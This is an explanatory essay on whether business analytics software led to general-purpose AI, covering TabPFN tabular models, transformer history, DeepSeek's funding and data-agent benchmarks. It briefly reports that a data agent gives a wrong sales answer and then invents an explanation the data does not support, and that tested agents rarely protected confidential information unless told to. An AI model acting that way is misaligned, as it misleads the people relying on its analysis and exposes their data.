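Someone who worked in the field had almost the opposite impression and thought speech and image recognition were rapidly approaching human levels. Tyler, who linked to his talk, agreed that narrow fields such as chess and go often have their own tricks, but repeated his view that search and trading require breadth. He suspected that people who insist on the distinction are mostly trying to market projects that aren't yet expert at anything.

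The critic then argued, more specifically, that neural networks can't in general tell whether a drawing is one connected piece unless they have loops that feed their output back in, and that nobody knew how to make networks with loops learn reliably. The reply was that researchers had already solved the learning problem.

The claim about connected drawings comes from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert. Its theorems are still true, but they mainly concern networks with one layer of adjustable connections, and developers went on to use more layers. The claim about loops was out of date when the critic made it. A looped network had won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009, and by 2016 Google was translating with such networks. Most of today's language models don't even have such loops inside the network.

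The remark about support vector machines was an exaggeration, since they could already read handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%. But the critic was right that people usually had to choose what such programs looked at. Then in 2012, a neural network that learned its own features from raw pixels cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from about 26% to about 15%. People largely stopped choosing features by hand for images, sound and text, though they still decide which columns go into a sales table.

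Networks can improve enormously without any analytics product becoming general, so none of this shows that Tyler was right about trading programs. Rejecting the distinction also doesn't imply that general intelligence is imminent. Another commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* disagreed with Goertzel's view and therefore expected AGI in a century or two rather than within decades, presumably because a great many narrow advances would have to come first.

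Pearl proved that purely observational data can't answer questions about interventions, and that result still holds. He also wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could answer a question about an intervention it had never encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes. That claim is now out of date. Language models can give sensible answers to such questions, partly because they have learned from text in which people describe experiments, bans and their effects. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, these answers come from regularities in the training data and not from causal understanding. Even if so, Pearl's proof doesn't rule out good answers, because a written report of an experiment contains causal information that a table of past sales lacks.

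## How general are models trained on business tables?

A tabular foundation model can make predictions from a new table without anyone first fitting a formula to it. The same model could forecast both the retailer's heater sales and a hospital's admissions. These models are the closest thing today to the broadening version, because developers improve them for ordinary business predictions, such as which customers will leave, and each release can handle more kinds of table than the last.

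### Why analysts start again with every table

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) explains why this took so long. The same value can mean different things in different tables, whereas a word means much the same thing in every document. The number 40 is a heater's price in the retailer's table and might be a patient's age in the hospital's. Analysts therefore fit, tune and test a separate model for each table, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes.

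For about 20 years, the best type of model for business tables was usually gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is December and whether a heater's price is above £42, with a prediction at the end of each path. Boosting adds many small trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The method is accurate, but the questions in trees trained on heater data are specific to heaters.

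### Learning from invented tables

TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues developed mainly at the University of Freiburg, learns the fitting procedure itself. They trained it on about 100 million tables generated by a program, none of which contained data about real customers. To make each table, the program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and feeds random numbers into the top. It calculates each quantity from its causes, using a randomly chosen rule such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds some noise. It then picks some of the quantities as columns and another as the outcome, and deletes some of the values because real tables have gaps.

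The developers then hide the outcome in some rows of each table and train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the hidden entries from the rest of the table. Every table follows a different rule, so memorising rules doesn't help, and the network has to learn to work out a new rule from the rows it is given. The developers only had to do this training once, and it took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

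An analyst can then give the network a real table and new rows whose outcomes are unknown. The network predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass, without changing its parameters. Language models do something similar when a prompt contains a few worked examples, and researchers call both "in-context learning".

### A prediction from five customers

Suppose the retailer knows whether five loyalty-card customers stopped shopping there:

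| Customer | Days since last visit | Purchases last year | Left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 90 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 75 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | No |

A sixth customer last visited 100 days ago and made 9 purchases last year. The network estimates *p*(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability of an outcome *y* for a new row *x* given the table *D*. Here *D* is all five rows, including the last column, *x* is (100, 9), and *y* is "yes" or "no".

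To calculate this exactly, one would have to consider every rule that could have produced the table. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a similar model, gives the formula:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *φ*) *p*(*φ* | *D*) d*φ*

Each *φ* is a possible rule. The formula weights each rule's prediction for the new customer by how probable the rule is given the table, then adds up the results.

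Suppose there were only two possible rules, equally likely at the start. Under the "absence" rule, customers have an 80% chance of leaving if they have stayed away for more than 60 days, and a 20% chance otherwise. Under the "purchases" rule, the chance is 80% for customers with fewer than five purchases and 20% for the rest. The absence rule fits every customer except the fifth, so it would produce these five outcomes with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.082. The purchases rule fits only three customers, which gives 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.020. The absence rule is therefore four times as likely, with a probability of 80%. It gives the new customer an 80% chance of leaving, while the purchases rule gives 20%. Weighted by the rules' probabilities, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

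TabPFN's generator can produce far too many rules for anyone to calculate this sum directly, but training approximates the answer. Of all the invented tables containing these five rows and this sixth customer, 68% would have "yes" as the hidden entry. A network that outputs 68% has the smallest expected error, so training pushes it towards that number.

The generator's range of rules limits how good the answer can be. If customers leave because a rival has opened nearby, neither of the two rules above will help. *Seldon TFM family* makes the same point about real models, which work well to the extent that a real table resembles the invented ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* warns that generic training may bias predictions about how people choose between products. Although the generator uses causes and effects, the network only predicts who will leave, so Pearl's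 limit on what recorded data can show about interventions still applies.

### How good are the predictions?

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They repeated each test ten times, holding back a random tenth of the rows, and tuned competing methods for up to four hours. On the 29 datasets where the outcome was a category, TabPFN scored 0.939 without tuning, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the best of the untuned boosted trees. Tuning raised the scores to 0.952 and 0.822. Where the outcome was a number, the tuned scores were 0.968 for TabPFN and 0.875 for CatBoost, although CatBoost did better on some individual datasets. In the category tests, TabPFN ran for 2.8 seconds and scored higher than a combination of the strongest competing methods tuned for four hours.

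These scores may make the difference look bigger than it is. On each dataset, Hollmann and colleagues gave the best method a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. When the task is to predict a category, such as whether a customer will leave, the underlying measure is how often a method gives a higher risk to a customer who left than to one who stayed. If the worst method ranked 88% of such pairs correctly and the best ranked 90%, a gap of 0.13 in the scores would be only about a quarter of a percentage point.

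Later versions accept much larger tables. The limits below come from Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (tested above) | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

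TabPFN-3 can also take 2,000 columns if the table has no more than 100,000 rows. Large tables are a problem because the network compares rows with each other. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review of these models, notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so 100 times as many rows need about 10,000 times as many comparisons. The retailer's table gains 200,000 rows a day and would reach a million in five days. An analyst would have to total the sales by week or decide which rows to leave out.

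Whether the models predict well from tables this large is disputed. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the model beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 datasets with between 100,000 and a million rows. But *Beyond IID* (2026), a broader comparison, found that TabPFN-3 fell far behind older methods on 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows. Several Prior Labs researchers worked on *Beyond IID*, so hostility to the product can't explain the difference. The choice of datasets and rival methods probably matters. The company's test used boosted trees and one other tabular foundation model, while *Beyond IID* also included conventional neural networks tuned for each dataset, which were among the strongest methods.

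Statisticians call rows "IID" when they come independently from the same source. *Beyond IID* also tests harder cases, such as predicting later events from earlier ones, or predicting for a country or hospital that is missing from the table. The retailer would have a missing group like this if it opened its first shop in Scotland. Across 142 datasets, tabular foundation models were clearly the best on half and matched the best older method on another 20%. Once the analysis allowed for other differences, they had significantly more trouble only with tables of more than 100,000 rows and with predictions for groups missing from the table. *Beyond IID* concludes that the models are "not yet fully general for tabular data".

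Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claims to have closed most of the gap. It came first overall on the same benchmark, but conventional neural networks, tuned and combined, remained ahead on large tables, later events and missing groups. These results again come from the developer, which handled some of the grouped data slightly differently from the official procedure. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, a paper from outside the company, reaches the less favorable conclusion stated in its title.

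### Several tables at once

Firms rarely keep all their data in one table. The retailer has separate tables for customers, purchases and products, linked by card numbers and product codes. To predict which customers will leave, software has to combine each customer's details with a purchase history that may be one row long or a thousand.

One solution is to flatten the database, for example by adding each customer's number of purchases and average spending to the customer table. An ordinary tabular model can then use that table, but two customers with the same figures will look alike even if one's spending is rising and the other's is falling. Relational foundation models such as KumoRFM, a closed-source commercial product, instead use the linked tables directly and can make predictions for a new database without being trained on it.

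In Prior Labs' tests on a public benchmark called RelBench, the best method was still RelGNN, a neural network that researchers train and tune separately for each prediction task. TabPFN-REL, the company's own relational system, came second, ahead of KumoRFM. Prior Labs competes with Kumo, which is a fair reason to question the comparison. It tested the second version of KumoRFM itself but had to rely on published figures for the first, which it suspects are too high. In September 2026, Prior Labs reported first place for an updated TabPFN-REL on a newer benchmark with 21 tasks, which its staff had helped to create. The updated system won fairly narrowly, beating its strongest rival in 57% of the comparisons.

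### From heaters to handwriting

TabPFN does the fitting that the analyst had to do in the earlier hospital example. Prior Labs counts more than 200 published research applications of it, including 98 in healthcare and 41 in manufacturing, so one model now does work that used to need hundreds.

The developers used the transformer from language research without starting from a trained language model, so the ability to predict from new tables counts as the model's own. That ability has broadened through the kind of gradual improvement that the broadening version describes. TabPFN-2.5 was bad at patterns that rise and fall rapidly, so for TabPFN-3 Prior Labs changed its generator to produce better examples of them. It also added tables with spatial patterns and tables that change over time, and for TabPFN-3.5 it made the tables with separate groups more realistic. TabPFN-3.5 had no special training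 on time series, but it forecasts them better than an earlier version that Prior Labs trained specifically for forecasting.

However, all of this breadth is within one kind of task. McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, points out that once TabPFN has stored a table, it is mathematically a function that turns *x* into *y*, like any other fitted model. It doesn't decide which outcome is worth predicting, or what to do about a customer who is likely to leave.

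Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of TabPFN outside its field in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*. They gave TabPFN-3 pictures of handwritten digits, with each picture as a row of 784 brightness values and the digit as the outcome. Given one example of each digit, it was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 98.6% with 2,000 examples of each, which was better than boosted trees and slightly worse than a network designed for images. The input didn't show which values came from neighbouring points in the picture, so TabPFN should do about as well if someone scrambled every picture in the same way, even though a person could no longer read the digits.

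Nakerst and colleagues also tested it on telling French words from German ones, using up to 15 letters of each word as columns. Accuracy rose from 62.4% with 50 words per language to 88.2% with 10,000. On small photographs from 100 categories, with 100 examples of each, accuracy was only 11.2%, well above the 1% expected from guessing but far too low to be useful. Compressing each photograph to 200 numbers raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, so Nakerst and colleagues think the main problem was that the model has no built-in information about how images are arranged in space.

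They suggest that training on invented causes and effects allowed TabPFN to succeed outside its field, and that such training may be important for generalising across many kinds of task. Their own comparison gives reason to doubt this. Boosted trees had no such training, yet they overtook TabPFN on the French and German words once they had at least 500 examples per language, and finished about three points ahead. TabPFN may have succeeded largely because many problems become ordinary prediction once someone has written them as a table.

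All three tests also have the same form as predicting which customers will leave. Identifying "Zeitung" as German does not require knowing that it means "newspaper", and a model that can identify the language can't translate a sentence. These models are even further from planning. Researchers have used TabPFN in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, but a model that only predicts outcomes needs another program to choose the actions.

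A language model's task could in principle be put in a table, with the preceding words in columns and the next piece of text as the missing entry, so the table format may not be the obstacle. TabPFN-3 couldn't do this task because it can choose between at most 160 categories, while a language model chooses between tens of thousands of pieces of text. The content of the training data is a more serious difference. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens, or units of data, which is comparable to the amount used for some large language models. All of them came from invented tables, so the model learned a great deal about the patterns in tables but nothing about the world that real tables describe.

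### Adding words to the table

Text could supply some of the missing knowledge. If a customer's row includes the note "returned heater, smelled of burning", a model that can use the note's meaning is more likely to predict what the customer will do next. Prior Labs' commercial models accept text directly, and TabPFN-3.5 came first on a benchmark of 108 tables with names, addresses and notes. However, the company compared it with results from the benchmark's original paper, so the comparison leaves out models released since then. The company also keeps secret how its commercial versions work.

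Other systems rely on a separate model to read text. In *Beyond IID*, a language model turns each piece of text into 32 numbers, which become extra columns. For short entries, this usually gave better predictions than a simple method based on word frequencies. For long ones, the simple method nearly always predicted better, perhaps because 32 numbers are too few to represent a long complaint. Prior Labs similarly uses a separate image model to turn pictures into numbers. Abilities that come from a separate model don't count towards the broadening version.

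A more radical option is to give the whole table to a language model as text and ask for the missing entry. SAP, the German business-software company that bought Prior Labs in 2026, claims in a press release that large language models have only a rudimentary understanding of tables, numbers and statistics (MRN-News, *SAP plant, Prior Labs zu übernehmen und Europas führendes Frontier-KI-Lab aufzubauen*, 2026). SAP was about to buy the leading maker of an alternative when it made this claim, so the claim needs independent confirmation. *Beyond IID* cites more than a dozen studies that test language models this way but does not include any in its own comparison.

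The two approaches probably have different strengths. With no past data, a language model can guess that someone who hasn't visited for 100 days is more likely to leave, because it has learned from text what "days since last visit" means. TabPFN would have no basis for a guess. A new shop with only five customers might also do better with the language model. With 10,000 rows, a good prediction depends less on general knowledge and more on weighing the numbers carefully, which TabPFN is trained to do.

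### What the developers want

The developers' published plans are mostly about better predictions. According to Tech.eu's *SAP acquires Prior Labs just 18 months after launch in €1B+ deal* (2026), Prior Labs wants to work on business data, scientific discovery, cause and effect, linked tables and AI agents, with "moonshots" in areas such as medical data and materials science. The list does not include general intelligence. Nakerst and colleagues come closest to a wider claim when they write that these models hold promise "well beyond the originally envisaged use cases". However, they are physicists testing someone else's model, and they too mean a wider range of predictions.

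Tech.eu reports that SAP paid over €1 billion for the company, but SAP said in its press release that it will invest more than €1 billion over four years and that the purchase price is undisclosed. Either way, a business-software firm is paying for long-term AI research, as the sponsorship version would predict, though the research it is funding is on structured data. In a statement that Tech.eu reproduces, SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, said that the greatest untapped opportunity in business AI "wasn't large language models".

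SAP still plans to use both. By September 2026, it was offering TabPFN-3.5 to customers through its AI platform (SAP, 2026), and the press release about the purchase mentions supplying Prior Labs' models to Joule, SAP's system of AI agents. The agents would presumably handle the conversation and call the table model for numbers.

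## Where did general-purpose AI come from, and what does it owe to business software?

The language models that SAP plans to combine with TabPFN use a design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translating between languages. OpenAI and others then trained models with this design on very large amounts of ordinary text, so their general abilities did not come from business tables. But Google earned most of its money by analysing data, and so did the hedge fund behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This history therefore supports the sponsorship version much better than the other two.

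### From translation to text of every kind

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design, called the transformer. Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer processes all the words together. It turns each word into a list of numbers, then calculates how much every other word matters to that word. In "The heater fell off the shelf because it was loose", a well-trained network gives "shelf" a high weight when processing "it", and mixes a large share of the numbers for "shelf" into those for "it". The network repeats this process over several layers. Graphics chips can do many of these calculations at once, which makes training fast.

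On a standard English-to-German test, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with human ones. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips. From English to French, it beat every earlier single model with less than a quarter of the computation used to train the previous best one. The reduced computation probably mattered more than the two-point gain, because it allowed developers to train much larger versions on much more text.

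A transformer trained only on pairs of English and German sentences can only translate. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory, instead trained transformers to predict the next piece of ordinary text. It trained GPT-2 (2019) on about 8 million web pages, and the model could summarise articles and answer questions, though often badly, without any training for either task. GPT-3 (2020) was more than 100 times as large and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples.

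Translation fits Tyler's idea of a driving problem quite well, since it produced an invention whose main uses turned out to be outside translation. The example also supports his view that work on a narrow application can lead to general intelligence. But translation isn't business analysis, and the models became general only after OpenAI replaced the narrow task with a much broader one.

### Why text requires more knowledge than sales

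A model needs some chemistry to predict the end of "Sodium reacts with chlorine to form", and some idea of how people behave to predict what a woman says when her brother asks for a third loan. Developers measure the error on each token (a word or part of a word) as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose learning some chemistry raises the probability a model gives the right word from 1% to 50%. Its error on that word then falls from 6.6 bits to 1 bit.

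If one token in 100,000 depends on chemistry in this way, learning the subject reduces the average error by less than 0.0001 bits. A firm that had to pay for a separate chemistry program would not build one for so small a gain. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so about 3 million of them would have depended on chemistry, and training on each one would have slightly improved the network's predictions about chemistry. The same procedure also teaches a large enough network about law and football, without anyone having to decide whether each subject is worth adding.

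The retailer's table contains no such lessons. If a rail strike keeps customers away, the table shows forty fewer heater sales, just as it would if a till had broken, so even an enormous network couldn't learn from it what a strike is.

This explains why predicting text rewards breadth, but it doesn't prove that prediction alone leads to general intelligence. If most web pages repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts them well will repeat it too. Developers therefore train their models further, on people's ratings of their answers and on tasks whose results a program can check.

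### What Google's advertising paid for

Google could afford translation research largely because of search advertising. Advertising brought in about 86% of the revenue of Alphabet, its parent company, in 2017. Search advertising depends on data analysis. When someone searches for "fan heater", Google ranks the adverts roughly by multiplying what each advertiser will pay for a click by the predicted chance of a click. If a retailer offers £2 and its advert has a 3% chance of a click, the advert is worth 6p each time it appears. If a rival offers £1 and its advert has an 8% chance, that advert is worth 8p and gets the better position. Over billions of searches, slightly better predictions are worth a great deal of money.

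Tyler thought search companies had an "obvious need" for superintelligent machines, and in 2019 Google began using BERT, a language model based on the transformer, to interpret search queries. Analytics income paid for the research, and Google's main product benefited from it, but the transformer came from work on translation, not from the software that ranks adverts.

OpenAI fits the sponsorship version less well. It started with donations and later took billions of dollars from Microsoft. Microsoft sells Power BI, one of the leading BI products, but it makes most of its money from cloud computing, office software and other products, so it isn't strictly an analytics sponsor.

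### What High-Flyer gave DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its investments, is a better example because it does little except analyse data and trade on the results. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023, available in an unofficial English translation) is an interview in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explains why the fund was moving into language models. The fund started in 2015 and in 2019 created an AI company, which built a computing cluster with 1,100 graphics chips for about 200 million yuan. A second cluster followed in 2021, with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a budget of 1 billion yuan. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new language-model company DeepSeek.

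The fund supplied money, chips and staff. Liang told Yu that High-Flyer was one of DeepSeek's funders and had "an adequate R&D budget", and that some of its employees would work at DeepSeek at first because the new company was short of people. He didn't say how much money was involved. The Edge Singapore also reports that DeepSeek drew computing resources from the fund. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) dates Liang's purchases of thousands of Nvidia chips to 2021.

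The chips may have been the most valuable part, because the United States later restricted sales of such chips to China. Liang told Yu in another interview in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was "never money, but the embargo on high-end chips". This supports Tyler's argument that rich firms get good hardware earlier.

An, Bi and colleagues (2024) describe the second cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. They used a cheaper version of the A100 system that ran basic calculations at about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard one. With a simpler network as well, the cluster cost about half as much as one built from the standard system. They also wrote their own software for sharing results between chips, storing data and restarting jobs after a failure. The paper appeared under DeepSeek's name, but the cluster is two years older than the company, so High-Flyer seems to have passed on engineering experience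 along with the machines.

No published account appears to show that DeepSeek reused a trading model. Liang told Yu that the language models were "not directly related to quants or finance", and that a few chips would have been enough if the fund had only wanted to trade. He had an interest in making DeepSeek look like more than a hedge fund's side project, but An and colleagues partly support his account. They designed the cluster for deep learning in general, when popular models for images and text were mostly small, and later added faster links between the chips to train large language models.

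High-Flyer came closest to the broadening version in research that Liang mentioned to Yu. The fund wanted to know whether a single method could describe the entire financial market, and whether that method would apply more widely. Nothing Liang said suggests that DeepSeek's models came out of this work.

Liang also didn't need AGI for trading. He had studied AI at university and tried several other fields before he succeeded in finance. He compared buying the chips to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people who want to play. Another owner with the same profits might have spent them on something else. Liang found that venture capitalists worried about funding research because they wanted a product quickly and a way to sell their shares. Goertzel had a similar problem at Webmind, but Liang already owned a profitable fund.

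### When the fund was no longer enough

According to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom*, High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, and one outside investment director thought the firm's fees could have exceeded $700 million.

This was still small compared with what DeepSeek needed next. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in its first round of outside funding, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. The other 30 billion is about six times the fund's estimated fees for 2025, an exceptional year. According to *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (Huxiu, 2026), the internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and DeepSeek was planning to raise another 50 billion in August.

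A hedge fund is also a risky source of long-term funding. Huxiu reports that all nine High-Flyer products with published results lost more than 20% in July 2026, and all but one were down for the year. If DeepSeek had still depended on High-Flyer, it might have had to cut its research just as its rivals were spending more.

### How the three versions score

People disagree about whether any current model passes the Oxford test, so this score is provisional. It is based on where the most general systems so far came from.

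The broadening version has little support, because none of the leading general models began as an analytics product that its makers improved until it could do unrelated work. Tabular foundation models come closest, but they only make predictions. The history of the transformer gives some support to a wider claim, that work on a commercially useful narrow task can produce a general method, though someone still had to choose a broader task to train the transformer on.

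The integrated-design version of the idea is no better supported. Webmind tried to combine text and numbers in one system, and a current language model can read a news report, write a program to analyse a table of prices and explain the result. But no BI product funded the development of such models. Companies mostly started buying general models for data analysis after the models were already good at many other things, whereas Webmind needed paying customers while its engine could still do very little.

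The claim that business systems funded general-purpose AI is partly right. Search advertising paid for the transformer, and a trading firm launched DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was following other developers. It began hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was becoming popular, and one of its first aims was to reproduce GPT-4. It was mainly OpenAI that extended the transformer from translation to general text, using money from other sources.

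Tyler's ranking, with search companies ahead of traders and conglomerates, looks fairly good by comparison. Google and High-Flyer represent the first two groups, and Tencent, with its games, payments and many other businesses, arguably represents the third. He also left out sellers of BI software, none of which has built a leading general model. But his list omits specialised laboratories that depend on investors' money, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was forecasting who would build the first superintelligent machine, which nobody has done yet.

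### One question, from English to answer

BI companies have instead become customers for general models. A data agent is a language model with tools that answers questions about data by writing and running queries or code. Suppose a manager at the retailer types, "Which heater sold best last winter?" The agent first looks up the names of the tables and columns. It then writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases:

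```sql
SELECT product, SUM(units) AS units_sold, SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM sales
WHERE category = 'Heater'
  AND sale_date >= '2025-12-01'
  AND sale_date < '2026-03-01'
GROUP BY product
ORDER BY units_sold DESC;
```

This adds up the units and the money for each heater from December to February, then sorts the products by units. The database returns:

| Product | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
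| Convector heater | 6,300 | £378,000 |
| Fan heater | 6,000 | £240,000 |
| Oil-filled radiator | 4,500 | £405,000 |
| HTR-FAN | 400 | £16,000 |

The agent replies that the convector heater sold best, with 6,300 units. This is wrong. The York till still uses the old code for fan heaters, so their sales are split between the second and last rows, which add up to 6,400. The database doesn't report an error because the query is valid SQL and the sums are correct.

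The answer also depends on what "best" means. By revenue, the oil-filled radiator comes first. Snowflake, which sells data warehouses, similarly notes that "top-performing products" could refer to revenue, profit margin, units or customer ratings, and that column names can be as unhelpful as "trn_val_01". "Last winter" is just as vague, since a retailer that sells a lot of heaters in November might want to include that month.

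More errors can occur when the data are in several tables. If the agent had to get the category from a product list that contained the convector heater twice, once for each supplier, joining the two tables would count every convector sale twice. Husain (2026), in *Evals for Data Agents*, describes further problems, such as codes that don't match between databases and values buried in free text. The agent can also go wrong in the last step, for example by adding that customers prefer convectors because they are quieter, when nothing in the table supports that explanation.

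BI software can help with some of this, because many products let a firm store agreed definitions, such as which codes mean "fan heater" and whether "best" refers to units or revenue. An agent that uses these definitions would answer the manager's question correctly, but somebody has to write and update them.

### How well do data agents do?

Researchers have published tests to measure how often such errors occur. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 632 tasks from realistic company databases, which average more than 700 columns, compared with about 27 in the original Spider test. Some tasks need queries of more than 100 lines. The best agent in 2024 solved 21.3% of them all. XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, removed this version in May 2025. The Lite version, in which a system only has to write the query, therefore gives a better comparison over time. The best Lite result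 was 5.7% in 2024, and Hao AI Lab later took the lead with 30.35%. In Interfaze's more recent table, *Spider-2.0-Lite*, the best models score about 50%. Interfaze sells AI models and ranks its own first, so this figure needs independent confirmation.

The text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD uses smaller databases. Google claimed first place on it in June 2026 with 80.04%, compared with about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. BIRD's reported human score is 92.96%.

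*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from the payments company Adyen. The agent gets more than 100,000 payment records and a manual of fee rules, and has to combine them over several steps. One question is how a merchant's fees would change if it moved to a different business category. The agent can calculate the new fee because the manual states the rules, even though the question resembles those that Pearl says past records can't answer.

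In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) tested agents on 19 kinds of sales and customer-service task in a simulated company. In some tests, the agent received the whole request at once. In others, a second language model played a user who revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for what it needed.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
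| Spider 2.0-Lite | 5.7% (2024) | About 50% (2026) |
| BIRD | 73.0% (2024) | 80.0% (June 2026) |
| DABstep, hard tasks | 14.6% (early 2025) | 45.2% (undated listing) |
| CRMArena-Pro, whole request | 58% (May 2025) | None found |
| CRMArena-Pro, conversation | 35% (May 2025) | None found |

The later DABstep figure comes from Wizwand, a site that collects published scores and may miss higher ones. In a separate Wizwand table, *Data Analysis on DABStep hard*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best single model in January 2026, with 37.04%. Adyen has stopped validating new results because it is preparing a second version of the test. The CRMArena-Pro scores come from models of early 2025, so they are probably a poor measure of the best agents now.

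### Faults in the tests

The answer keys are often wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the 498 questions in a widely used part of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 questions they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow, another version of Spider 2.0. In one Spider question, the key has longitude and latitude mixed up, so its query is for weather in the wrong place. A BIRD question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the key also includes kindergarten. Jin and Zhu used the Spider answers from August 2025, which the benchmark's makers updated in October, so some of the Spider errors may be gone.

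Jin and Zhu then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 agents on them. One agent rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The old and new rankings were only weakly related, so a firm that chose its agent from the original leaderboard could easily have chosen badly.

Google's 80% on BIRD is also difficult to interpret. If the leaderboard's questions have the same error rate, only about 47% of them have sound answers. A faulty answer key can still produce the right result by luck, but a system that scores 80% probably matches many wrong answers. Developers may also have adjusted their systems to BIRD's quirks, in which case a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean better answers for the retailer.

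DABstep has a different weakness, which is that its 378 hard tasks are variants of only 23 basic questions, with details such as the month or merchant changed. If the 378 tasks were independent, a score of 45% would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. But if an agent tends to get all the variants of a question right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 23, and the standard error is about 10 points. The rise from 14.6% to 45.2% is too large to be mostly chance, but small gaps between leading agents may be due to chance alone.

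Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to generate their company's records and to judge whether agents protected confidential information. Almost none did unless instructed to, and those instructions often made them worse at their tasks. Salesforce sells products meant to make agents more reliable, so it benefits from showing that ordinary ones are unreliable. But it has published the data, so other researchers can check the results.

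Newer tests are closer to an analyst's daily work. *BIRD-INTERACT* contains 600 tasks with ambiguous requests and follow-up questions. A 54-question test from the EPIC Data Lab at Berkeley requires at least five attempts at each question, because an agent's answer may change from day to day. *DAComp* (Lei, 2026) reports success rates below 20% for building and maintaining the pipelines that prepare a firm's data, and average scores below 40% for open-ended analysis. Agents were apparently still much better at writing a single query than at running the whole process.

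### Business software as a training ground

Business software may also contribute to general intelligence by providing tasks on which developers train general models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful steps more likely. This requires a task, somewhere to carry it out and an automatic way to check the result. Business systems often have all three. If the retailer asks for a refund on a faulty heater, a program can check whether the model found the right order, applied the returns policy and entered the correct amount.

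Snowflake has used database queries to train a language model on a small scale. It started with a general language model and rewarded it when its SQL queries returned the right result. The resulting model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, is better at databases, but this is weak evidence that business software can contribute to general intelligence, because practice at a single task tends to produce a specialist.

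A simulated company could teach a model a wider range of skills. CRMArena-Pro was built for testing, but a developer could use the same kind of environment for training. CRMArena-Pro has 25 types of linked records, such as customers, orders and complaints, and an agent has to search them, read call transcripts, apply company policy and talk to a user. These tasks are much closer to the Oxford test than forecasting heater sales is. *ERPBench* (2026) extends the idea to business decisions in competitive markets, where the result also depends on what other firms do.

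Real records would probably be better than invented ones, but firms have good reasons not to share them. The retailer's tables would show its rivals what it pays for heaters, and its loyalty-card data would identify customers. Huang and colleagues give the lack of public business data as a reason for inventing their own. They based their simulated company's structure on Salesforce's products and used a general model to write the records. About two-thirds of the professionals who tried the simulated companies rated the data as realistic. Lei and colleagues instead collected queries from public tutorials and forums, but only 547 met their standards.

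Adyen used 95 basic questions, drawn from real ones its own analysts had asked, after removing identifying details. That is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of tokens in a language model's training text. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a model can practise the same task thousands of times with different details, but it would then be learning Adyen's fee rules more than business in general.

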